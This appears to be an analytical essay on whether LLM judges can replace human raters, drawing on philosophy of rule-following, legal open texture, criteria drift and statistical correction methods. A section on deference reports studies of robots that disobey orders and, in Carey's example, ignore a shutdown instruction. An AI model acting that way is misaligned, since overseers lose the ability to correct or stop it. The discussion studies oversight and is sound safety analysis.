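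The researchers then checked whether the models relied on gender stereotypes. They compared two similarity scores:

$$\Delta = \text{sim}(\text{"a woman is walking"}, \text{"a doctor is walking"}) - \text{sim}(\text{"a man is walking"}, \text{"a doctor is walking"})$$

A model that ignores gender should give a Δ of about zero for every profession. The researchers measured the correlation between Δ and the share of women in each profession in the United States. It was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, and it had little connection with how well a model matched the human scores. The human ratings used in training did not indicate whether to use the stereotype, so chance largely determined how much each model relied on it.

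Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of training data that rewards the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining that system on the same images would probably reproduce the fault. With underspecification, retraining produces a different model each time, and some of those models may be fine. A developer can therefore look for a judge that passes extra tests and still agrees with people just as often, but has to know which tests to run.

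These were small models from 2020, but current judges show the same pattern. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost identical kappas on MT-Bench and very different ones on JudgeBench.

### Plus and quus

Philosophers discuss a more radical version of the problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) traces to Wittgenstein and to Saul Kripke's 1982 book about him. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that when the person said "plus" in the past, they meant another function, quus:

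$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If that is what they meant, the right answer is 5. Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions, so their past answers can't show which one they had in mind. Similarly, an AI judge might have learned what people mean by "harmful", or it might have learned a rule that matches people's judgments on every drug in the validation set but treats advice about any newer drug as harmless.

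Kripke challenges the ordinary view that what a speaker meant in the past determines which uses are correct in the future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* calls this view classical realism. One natural defence of it is that a person meant addition because they were disposed to add. *Rule Following*, a teaching handout, lists three objections: a person's dispositions cover only finitely many sums, nobody has any disposition about extremely large numbers, and a person could never get a rule wrong if their own dispositions defined it.

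The last of these matters most for AI judges. A developer can easily study a judge's dispositions by running it on any case. But if "harmful" meant whatever the judge labels harmful, none of its labels could be mistaken. The developer therefore has to get the standard from another source.

In what he calls a sceptical solution, Kripke accepts that no fact about one person fixes what they mean. Other people treat someone as meaning addition as long as that person's answers agree with theirs. This helps the case for AI judges, since people can treat a judge the same way while its answers agree with theirs. But this treatment is provisional because it depends on people continuing to compare answers, and a developer who dismisses every rater after validation has nobody left to do that.

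### Are people in a better position?

The main reply is that the same problem applies to people, since a human rater's past labels fit as many rules as a judge's do. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add 2, writes the series correctly up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that this is the same rule. Teachers rarely meet such a pupil. People find it natural to continue a series in similar ways, probably because they have similar bodies, upbringings and languages, and this shared background excludes most of the rules their past behaviour would allow.

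Language models have part of this background because they learned from human writing, which includes arguments, complaints, corrections and explanations of why something is harmful. A judge trained on this writing is very unlikely to adopt a rule like quus. The validation set then has to distinguish among a fairly small number of plausible rules instead of an infinite number of absurd ones.

The evidence is mixed on how far broad training narrows the choice. D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of an ordinary image classifier and of a larger one that had first learned from a far bigger collection of images. Pairs of copies of the ordinary classifier disagreed on 24.5% of familiar photographs and 50.9% of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Pairs of copies of the larger classifier disagreed on 9.4% and 25.3%. Broader training roughly halved the disagreement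 on unusual photographs, partly by making the copies more accurate, but copies with nearly identical test results still labelled a quarter of them differently.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, adjusted open models used as AI judges to match people's ratings of replies by online-shopping chatbots. One model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached an alpha of about 0.75 with people on the toxicity of replies it had not seen. On a different collection of toxic and harmless texts, its alpha was 0.41. Part of that drop may reflect a difference in format, since the second collection contained isolated texts instead of replies to customers. The adjusted model still scored higher than the unadjusted one on that collection, so some of what it had learned about toxicity carried over. The researchers could not separate what the judge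 had learned about toxicity from what it had learned about these particular raters' habits.

Shared training can also lead many judges to the same wrong rule, as it may have done with flattery in *EUDAIMONIA*. The reply therefore answers Kripke's sceptic better than it answers D'Amour and colleagues. Developers can ignore absurd rules, as they do with people, but they have to consider ordinary alternatives to the intended rule, such as one that relies on gender or length, because broadly trained models do learn those.

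### When the standard has no answer yet

Underspecification is a problem when a new case has a correct label that the judge may miss. But some new cases may have no correct label until somebody decides on one.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave examples of this in 1945. In one, an animal that seemed to be a cat later grows to gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People's previous use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether the animal is still one. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, quotes Waismann's explanation that nobody can foresee all the circumstances in which a statement would be true or false. Waismann called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness, which a more precise rule can remedy. A more precise definition of "cat" would still leave out circumstances that its author had not imagined.

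In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) made a similar point with a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He held that a general word has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of debatable ones.

Suppose a town council treats the park rule as a rating task. It has 200 old requests to bring cars, vans, motorcycles, pushchairs and picnic tables into the park, and people have labelled each one "vehicle" or "not a vehicle". An AI judge matches all 200 labels, so its raw agreement and kappa are both perfect. It could have followed any of at least three rules. One, which Hart describes, counts something as a vehicle if it normally travels on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power. Another counts anything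 that could seriously injure a person on foot, and a third counts anything with a combustion engine.

| Request | Land, person, own power | Could seriously injure | Combustion engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, van or motorcycle (in the 200) | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Pushchair or picnic table (in the 200) | Not | Not | Not |
| Electric toy car that a child rides | Vehicle | Not | Not |
| Bicycle | Not | Vehicle | Not |
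| Helicopter | Not | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Electric wheelchair | Vehicle | Not | Not |
| Electric scooter | Vehicle | Vehicle | Not |
| Petrol ambulance | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |

Hart criticised legal judges who pick out some features of a standard case and apply them everywhere, regardless of the consequences. Pomona College's course notes, *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), describe a similar error with a rule banning vehicles from a park. If every past case involved something with four wheels that travels on land and carries a person, a judge who relied on those features would let helicopters land in the park and keep wheelchairs out.

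Hart goes beyond the problem of underspecification and claims that for some requests none of the columns is correct. If the council wrote its rule before anyone rode electric scooters, it had no intention about them for a judge to discover. In Hart's words, whoever classifies such a case makes a decision "which is not dictated to him", and someone has to take responsibility for it. The decision can still be better or worse, and Hart thought a sound one depends on some idea of what the rule ought to achieve, such as keeping the park quiet or children safe. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, works through the scooter case and concludes that a court could decide it either way. The court's decision would settle part of what the rule means.

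### Predicting a decision and making it

An AI judge that has read the decisions of hundreds of other councils may be very good at predicting what the council will do. When it puts the chance of a scooter ban at 80%, bans might follow 80% of the time. But it is predicting a decision the council has yet to make. If the council asks the judge for a ruling, and the judge answers by predicting the council's ruling, nobody has considered whether scooters should be allowed.

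The council can also let the judge make the decision by resolving to treat its labels as final. A label of "vehicle" would then keep scooters out because the council gave the judge that authority, and the council would remain responsible for giving it. The 200 matching labels are some reason to expect sensible rulings, but they don't confer the authority. The council could also have authorised a coin toss, and Hart thought that decisions made without considering their consequences were hardly better than that.

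A council may have good reasons to want its rules applied mechanically. Hart accepted that in criminal law it may be fairer to give a word the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person, because people can then tell what the law forbids, but he regarded this as a choice of social policy. A developer who lets an AI judge settle every debatable case for the sake of speed and consistency is also making a policy choice, which can't be derived from an agreement rate.

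Lon Fuller, one of the critics of Hart's picture, denied that the words of a rule could ever determine an outcome by themselves, as *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts. His example was a working army truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, yet the rule hardly seems aimed at it. Fuller argued that a judge has to decide what a rule is in light of what it ought to be to serve its purpose, and that interpretation usually concerns whole sentences or pages, not single words. Similarly, all three rules count the ambulance in the table as a vehicle, but a park keeper would let it in.

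If Fuller is right, even cases that resemble the validation set can lack a settled answer. His argument also suggests that telling the judge what the rule is for would help. Current language models can reason about purposes and would probably let the ambulance in. But a stated purpose doesn't settle whether to allow the scooter if the council wanted both safety and easy access and never ranked them.

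Ronald Dworkin's criticism of Hart is more favourable to AI judges. He denied that legal judges have "strong discretion", the freedom to decide without being bound by any legal standard. He thought the law's principles usually supply a right answer even in hard cases. Roger Shiner considers the argument that Hart's own metaphors left him open to this criticism. If Dworkin is right, a sufficiently good AI judge could find the answer about scooters. But agreement on 200 labels for cars and picnic tables would be almost no evidence that it could, since none of those cases required weighing principles.

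A related weakness of Waismann's account, according to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, is that it doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. People might hesitate over the giant cat because the meaning of "cat" doesn't settle the case or because they don't know enough about the animal. Developers face the same uncertainty when raters hesitate. More information would help if the raters lack facts, but in a truly open case it would only postpone the decision.

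Open texture probably affects a small share of ratings in most projects. Most chatbot answers are clearly harmless and some are clearly dangerous, and the objection is no reason to keep human raters for those. A new human rater is also no better placed than an AI judge to settle the scooter question alone, because the council has authorised neither.

### Criteria that change during grading

Both Hart's argument and the usual validation procedure assume that people know their standard, at least for ordinary cases, before they start. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that the people in their study often didn't.

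They asked nine professionals who build products with language models to evaluate a model on the simple task of extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants used a tool called EvalGen, in which GPT-4 suggested criteria and the participants edited them. The tool then generated several automatic checks for each criterion, some written as code and some as instructions to an AI judge, while the participants graded outputs as good or bad. EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their grades.

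Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants at first rejected any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they have to grade some outputs before they can work out what their criteria are. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

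The participants also discovered that they meant different things by the same criterion. All of them wanted outputs without hashtags. For a tweet containing #Nike, one participant didn't want the company extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which looked for the # character. The check matched the second participant's grades but could not match the first's, no matter how many outputs that person graded.

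One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Labels like these can make a validation set look more reliable while making it a less accurate record of what the rater thinks. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6, averaging 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

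The study shows that criteria change early on, but it gives much weaker support for the idea that they never settle, because it had nine participants, one main task and no time for many rounds of grading. Shankar and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't end the drift, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so new outputs could prompt new changes. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see more students' mistakes, and to courts, whose standards develop as cases arrive. The comparison is plausible for a chatbot whose behaviour changes with every version, but for a narrow task such as extracting names, an afternoon's grading might have been enough to settle the criteria.

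Shankar and colleagues understate the case for a judge that keeps the original criteria. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised what they had wanted from the start, or they may have lowered their expectations after seeing what the model could do. In the second case, the first criterion was the better one, and a judge that kept applying it would have protected the standard. The change alone doesn't show which happened, so the participants would have to look at both criteria and decide which they endorse.

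An AI judge that isn't updated after validation keeps applying the same criteria, even if the person whose grades it was tested against changes theirs. Suppose the person requires outputs to contain only proper nouns, and the judge matches their grades on all 100 outputs, 20 of which contain mostly but not entirely proper nouns. If the person later decides that mostly proper nouns is acceptable, the judge is wrong about those 20 outputs by the new standard. Repeating the validation with the old grades would still show 100% agreement.

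Janusko and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating judges as fixed components, because guidelines, users' expectations and chatbots all change, and a judge that once matched human raters can gradually stop matching them. They propose leaving the language model unchanged and training only a short sequence of numerical inputs placed before the text. Updating a judge this way takes little computation, but it requires human ratings made under the new guidelines. Their experiment used 9,615 rated replies for training, each scored by three people.

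### Two roles of human judgement

The strength of these objections depends on what human ratings are for. In some tasks, a rating is evidence about a standard that exists independently of the raters. A rater who marks a wrong sum as correct, for example, has made a mistake, even if every other rater agrees. In other tasks, people's judgement helps settle the standard. There was no fact about whether the rule covered scooters until the council ruled on them.

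Where ratings serve only as evidence, agreement can justify replacing people, because it supports an estimate of how often the judge is right. Suppose there are two labels, people are right with probability a, the judge is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. Their rate of agreement is A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which gives

$$b = \frac{A + a - 1}{2a - 1}$$

If people are right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with them 86% of the time, the judge is right an estimated 95% of the time. This estimate is too high if the judge and the raters tend to make the same mistakes, and it doesn't cover kinds of case missing from the sample. But these are ordinary problems of evidence, and a developer can reduce them by testing the judge on planted errors or harder cases, or by using a second method of checking. If the judge proves more accurate than the raters, there is no reason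 in principle to keep the raters.

The formula does not apply to a case that people's judgement has yet to settle, because a and b have no independent right answer to refer to. In such cases, agreement shows how well the AI judge predicts what people decide. Even when an exit poll correctly predicts the winner of every seat in an election, nobody concludes that the poll could replace the vote. People can check the poll's accuracy only because the votes are counted.

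The comparison with voting exaggerates the authority of most human raters. A crowd worker who labels answers under a company's harm policy has no more authority than the AI judge to decide what the policy should be. The worker's labels are evidence of what the policy's authors meant. Those authors set the standard, together with the people the policy affects if the authors consult them. Guerdan and colleagues argue similarly that when a rubric allows raters to label an item in more than one way, whoever uses the judge for a particular purpose, such as removing toxic comments, should decide how to treat that item, not the raters or the judge.

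If a developer replaces all paid raters and keeps a few policy authors, those authors still need to rate some outputs themselves, though not necessarily many. In Shankar and colleagues' study, participants were in effect writing their own policy, and they could not state their criteria fully without grading outputs. Policy authors who never see outputs may not notice that their written policy differs from what they want.

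Someone who believes that meaning is use might object that AI judges can help settle a standard too, because if people come to accept judges' verdicts on open cases, those verdicts become part of how the word is used. This could well happen, since GPT-4's explanations made some of the MT-Bench raters who had disagreed with it willing to change their votes. People's judgement still settles the standard if they consider the judge's reasons and could reject them. But if they accept whatever the judge says, the standard becomes whatever the judge does, and Kripke's problem returns because the judge could no longer be wrong.

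### Sorting tasks between the two roles

Most real rating tasks combine the two roles in different proportions.

| Task | Where ratings are evidence | Where someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Whether the answer is correct | Almost nothing, apart from matters such as rounding |
| Factual support | Whether a source supports a claim | How much inference or approximation to allow |
| Tone | How readers in fact react to a text | Which readers matter and what tone to aim for |
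| Harm | Whether instructions would work and what damage they could do | How much risk to accept for how much benefit |
| Fairness | How a system treats different groups | Which differences in treatment are unjust |

Arithmetic hardly needs human raters, since a program can check the answers. Kripke's puzzle applies even here in theory, but developers don't have to solve it before trusting a calculator. Checking factual support requires only a little more human judgment. A summary that gives a figure of 46% as "about half" is a borderline case, but once a developer has decided how to treat approximations, the remaining questions have correct answers that people can get wrong. An AI judge that has high agreement with human raters on a good sample is a strong candidate for this task.

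Whether customers find a reply's tone rude is a factual question that a developer can answer by surveying them. A judge that accurately predicts their reactions can replace the survey as long as those reactions stay the same. But the survey can't show whether a bank should sound friendly or formal.

When raters judge harm, the two roles are easy to confuse because a single label usually covers both. Suppose a chatbot's answer explains which household cleaners produce a toxic gas when mixed. A chemist can say whether the explanation is correct and how dangerous the gas is. Whether the chatbot should give the answer depends on how the developer weighs the people who would avoid an accident against the few who might want to cause one. If raters only mark the answer "harmful" or "not harmful", high agreement doesn't show whether the AI judge has learned the chemistry, the weighing or both. Asking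 about each separately would let a developer hand over the factual part to the AI judge with much more confidence.

Fairness depends most on decisions about what should count as fair. Suppose a hiring system assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second are qualified. If it accepts exactly the qualified applicants, it accepts 60% of one group and 40% of the other. To accept 50% of each, it has to reject at least ten qualified people from the first group and accept at least ten unqualified people from the second. A judge could check without error whether the system accepted only the qualified applicants, or whether it accepted both groups at the same rate. Past labels could show which of these conditions raters tended to prefer, but not that an employer ought to adopt it, particularly if the raters never saw a case where the two conflict.

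## When should people still be asked, and about which cases?

Developers have to ask people when people's judgement defines the right answer. In other cases, a human rating is evidence about the right answer, and it is worth paying for only if it could change what the developer does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a simple version of this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot designed to do what is best for a person is uncertain whether its plan would do that. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for them to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

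Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, while switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 on average. If the robot asks first, a person who can tell the two cases apart allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking is never worse than acting, whatever probabilities the robot assigns, as long as the person chooses rationally.

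Asking is free in their game, but human ratings cost money and time. With p as the probability that the action is good, L as the loss from a bad one and c as the cost of asking, it pays to ask when

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

At a probability of 0.99, acting yields 9.5 and asking yields 9.9. The gain from asking is 0.4, so consulting a person whose time is valued at 0.5 is no longer worthwhile. The break-even probability is 0.9875.

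The same choice arises when an AI judge decides whether a chatbot may show an answer to a user. Above some level of reliability, asking a person costs more than it saves, which supports having a replacement threshold. But the threshold should depend on the harm a mistake would do. If a bad answer cost 400 instead of 40, the break-even point would rise to 99.875%. A fixed rule such as 80% agreement doesn't reflect either the harm or the cost of asking.

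People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Suppose the person in the numerical example decides wrongly 10% of the time. When p is 0.9, asking yields 7.7, which is still better than the 5 from acting alone. When p is 0.99, asking yields 8.87, which is worse than acting alone even with nothing subtracted for asking. A developer with a very good judge and careless raters would do better not to ask the raters.

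### When the probability is wrong

The calculation requires the probability that the judge is right in the case at hand, but a developer usually has only an average. Suppose a judge is right 99% of the time overall but 90% of the time on a new kind of case. For the new kind, the expected yield is 5 if the judge acts alone and 8.5 if it asks, after subtracting the 0.5 for asking. A developer who relies on the average would let the judge act alone, for an expected loss of 3.5 per case.

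In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a similar error in a simulated robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. The robot can follow an order or take the action it estimates the person would prefer. If its model includes everything the person cares about, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better when the person sometimes gives poor orders. In the simulations, the person's preferences depended on ten features. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because it made the robot more obedient.

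For an AI judge, a missing feature would be a quality that people care about but the judge doesn't take into account. The judge's confidence wouldn't fall when an answer lacked that quality.

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot always obeys but records how often an estimate based on a single order would have led it to disobey that same order. This should almost never happen if the model is adequate, so frequent conflicts suggest that the model is missing something and that the robot should go on obeying. A developer could similarly run an AI judge alongside human raters before replacing them, and look for human verdicts that no reading of the rubric explains.

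*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly deference can fail when it depends on the system's own calculations. In its example, a programming error gives the robot a reward function with the wrong sign 10% of the time. In half of those cases, the robot takes an action that causes the person a loss of 50 because it calculates a gain of 54. An off switch doesn't help, since the faulty robot also calculates that it should ignore the instruction to shut down. The proof that asking is never worse doesn't apply, because it assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. If the robot is instead hard-coded to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can get an average of 0.9 from the game, whereas without that rule every strategy loses.

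*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the two papers as disagreeing over whether this kind of disobedience is desirable or a flaw. They disagree less than that suggests, since Milli and colleagues also want systems to err on the side of obedience until the systems' models of people improve.

An AI judge that chooses which cases to pass to people has the weakness Carey describes. An error in its standard can affect both its verdict on a case and its decision not to pass that case on. Developers therefore need to send some cases to people by a rule the judge can't influence, most simply at random.

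### Correcting the judge's average

A random sample rated by people can also correct the judge's results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(X_i) - Y_i\right]$$

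Here f is the judge's verdict and Y is the person's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge alone rates N answers, and both rate another n. The formula takes the judge's average and subtracts its average error on the n answers people also rated.

Suppose a judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. On 200 others it passes 80% and people pass 74%, so it is too lenient by six points and the corrected pass rate is 76%. The 95% confidence interval is

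$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where σ² stands for the variance of the judge's errors (f − Y) or of its verdicts (f). If the judge and people disagree on 12% of the 200 answers, the judge must pass 18 that people fail and fail six that people pass. The variance of its errors is then 0.12 − 0.06², or 0.116. The three ways of estimating the pass rate compare as follows:

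| Estimate | Pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 82% | ±0.8 points |
| People alone, 200 answers | 74% | ±6.1 points |
| Judge corrected by people | 76% | ±4.8 points |

The judge's own figure has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin is centered on the wrong number. Correcting the figure with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as one from 330 human labels alone, because the variance of people's verdicts (0.192) is about 1.65 times that of the judge's errors (0.116). The equivalent number of labels is slightly lower once the uncertainty in the judge's own average is included.

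The interval is valid regardless of how the judge works or how often it is wrong. But the 200 answers must come from the same population as the 10,000, so a developer can't use only answers that attracted complaints. The judge must also be independent of the 200 labels, because adjusting its prompt to match them would make its measured error too small. The method treats people's ratings as correct, so any bias in them remains.

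Plain correction can do harm when the judge is poor. In the example, if the judge disagreed with people on 25% of answers and was still too lenient by six points, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

The terms are people's average on the shared answers and the judge's averages on the N and n answers. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The data determine the best weight, which is about 0.7 for the judge that disagrees on 12% of answers. At that weight, each human label is worth about 1.8 labels.

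These methods measure the judge's error instead of guessing at its cause. A wrong guess can make results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove a judge's preference for longer summaries, using 20 articles from SummEval, but people also tended to score the longer summaries in that set higher (the correlation between length and human score was 0.79). The correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method identified from 0.52 to 0.43.

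A correction measured on one model may also be wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for one model. Suppose a judge passes 82% of model A's answers and 79% of model B's, but is too lenient by six points on A and two on B. The true rates are 76% and 77%. A developer who measured the judge's error on A and applied it to both would get 76% and 73%, and would choose A, the worse model, because human data appeared to support it.

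When human labels are very scarce, it can help to set limits on how bad the judge could plausibly be. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the share of failures the judge catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags, restricting each share to a range based on the human labels. If a judge caught 14 of 20 failures, for example, the range for the share of failures caught would run from about 57% to 79%. This can bias the failure-rate estimate slightly, because the true share may lie outside the range, but it makes the estimate less erratic. The method's squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. When cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative. The gains were largest with few human labels.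 The method assumes that one model produced all the answers.

### How many human labels are enough?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it rates, correcting its ratings with human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by at most about half.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. A model and a judge each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge accepts the model's answers that match its own. If the two never err on the same question, the judge rejects 20% of the answers. Half of the rejected answers are correct, so a rejection is equally likely to be the model's mistake or the judge's. Even with the best weight on the judge's verdicts, each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. As both become more accurate, this figure approaches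 two without passing it.

The limit applies most directly to the strongest models, for which a developer may have no better judge. Dorner and colleagues also found smaller savings in practice than the theory allows. A judge that is clearly stronger than the model it rates can save more.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a way to plan the number of human ratings in advance. She objects to the common practice of collecting expert ratings, using them to show that a judge agrees with people, and then leaving them out of the main analysis. In her design, the judge rates everything, people rate a random part, and both sets of ratings go into the final estimate. Her variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings needed:

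$$n = \frac{n^*\,(1 - R^2)}{1 - R^2\, n^*/N}$$

Here n* is the number of human ratings the developer would need without a judge, N is the number of items the judge rates, and R² is the squared correlation between people's ratings and those predicted from the judge's. If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge and R² is 0.7, 65 human ratings are enough when the judge rates 2,000 items. With 100 human ratings, the judge needs to rate 400 items.

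Even an unlimited number of AI ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this example. A weak judge saves few human ratings. With an R² of 0.1 and a target of 100 ratings, doubling the judge's items from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92. With an R² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

With this approach, a judge doesn't have to reach a particular level of agreement to be useful, because a developer with a mediocre judge can keep more human raters. But the plan depends on an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot gives 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, the 65 human ratings are as informative as about 106, instead of the expected 200. Kim therefore recommends planning with a cautiously low value. For right-or-wrong answers, the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved suggests using no more than 0.5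 when the judge is no better than the model. At that value, human ratings are worth at most twice their number.

Kim also considers having people rate more of the cases where the judge is weak. In her example, the judge rates 500 items from each of two groups, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The smallest design that matches 200 human ratings needs 94, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. The reduction reaches 12.9% in Kim's most favourable comparison and is barely 2% when the groups differ less. For estimating an overall average, a plain random sample is nearly as good and much simpler.

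### Passing on the cases where the judge is unsure

These methods correct an average but leave each verdict as it was. A developer whose judge decides which answers users see needs to know which verdicts to trust. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let a judge decide a case only if its confidence is above a threshold, λ, chosen so that

$$P\left(f(x) = y_{\text{human}} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

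Here f(x) is the judge's verdict, y is the verdict of most people, c(x) is the judge's confidence and α is the share of disagreement the developer will accept.

To set the threshold, the developer needs a sample of cases that people have already rated. The developer starts with a very high threshold, counts the disagreements among the cases above it, and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. The developer then lowers the threshold step by step as long as the upper limit stays below α. Suppose α is 10% and 300 cases lie above the current threshold. With 20 disagreements, the upper limit is about 9% and the threshold is acceptable. With 25, the observed rate is 8.3%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the procedure stops. Jung and colleagues set the limit so that the guarantee would hold for at least 90% of calibration samples.

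One experiment used a chain of three judges. Mistral 7B, the cheapest, judged each case first. If its confidence was too low, the case went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. If GPT-4 wasn't confident either, the system gave no verdict. On pairs of Reddit summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and 500 calibration cases, the chain decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 repetitions. Using GPT-4 alone and accepting any verdict in which its confidence was at least 90% decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42.0% of repetitions.

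If a developer sent the undecided cases to people, those people would have to rate about 4,430 of every 10,000 summaries. A lower target leaves fewer cases for people to rate. On chatbot conversations with a target of 80%, the system decided 79.1% of cases, and the two cheaper judges handled most of them.

The guarantee holds for almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more cases undecided. Asking a judge how confident it is worked badly. GPT-4's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating verdicts that people shared from those they didn't (0.55, where guessing scores 0.5). Jung and colleagues instead gave the judge five sets of worked examples, each from a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities, so confidence is low when the five simulated annotators disagree. This raised the score to 0.72 and reduced the average gap between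 confidence and actual agreement from about 0.22 to 0.10.

The explanation that the judge was imitating different annotators has less support, because the gap still fell to 0.11 when the researchers replaced the annotators' labels with random ones. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from varying the examples. This makes the method easier to use, since a developer may not need detailed records of individual annotators.

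A developer can also send whole types of case to people. Kim cites a 2026 study of empathic communication that compared experts and AI judges on 21 qualities, with weighted kappas ranging from 0.17 to 0.86. When individual verdicts matter, it makes sense to have people rate the qualities near the bottom of that range and leave those near the top to the judge. The small savings in Kim's calculation don't count against this, because they apply to estimating an average. Somebody must first identify the types and measure agreement on each.

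### Does low confidence reveal new kinds of cases?

Jung and colleagues' guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the calibration sample. It also applies only on average across the cases the judge decides, so a judge can meet a 90% target and still be wrong about most cases of a rare new kind.

Such cases would reach people only if they also lowered the judge's confidence. Jung and colleagues found that their system tended to withhold a verdict where people considered the case subjective. This is useful, but a subjective case isn't necessarily a new one. People may disagree about a joke even though jokes are familiar to the judge, while advice about a new drug may look like ordinary advice that the judge has accepted many times. If the judge lacks the relevant fact, all five simulated annotators can make the same mistake with high confidence.

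AI judges can also miss rare problems that people would notice. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined judges that check test items for language models, including items from BLiMP, an English grammar test. Each BLiMP item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is supposed to be acceptable. About 5.5% of the pairs were flawed. The judges agreed with the majority of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, but a judge that approved every pair would have agreed on 94.5%. They found only 9% to 20% of the flawed pairs.

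A single person found 47% of the flawed pairs, but only about 16% of the pairs they flagged were really flawed. Their overall agreement with the majority was just 86.9%, so a developer who chose between one person and the AI judges by agreement would pick the AI judges and leave most of the flaws in the test. It would be better to use several people, or to have one person flag suspicious pairs for others to check.

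A random sample helps catch new kinds of cases because its selection doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. If a new kind makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of 50 cases a week has a 64% chance of including at least one in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. Raters must still recognise that the case is new, so they need a way to report cases the rubric doesn't cover. Random samples often miss very rare cases, so developers who know of a dangerous type should sample it separately.

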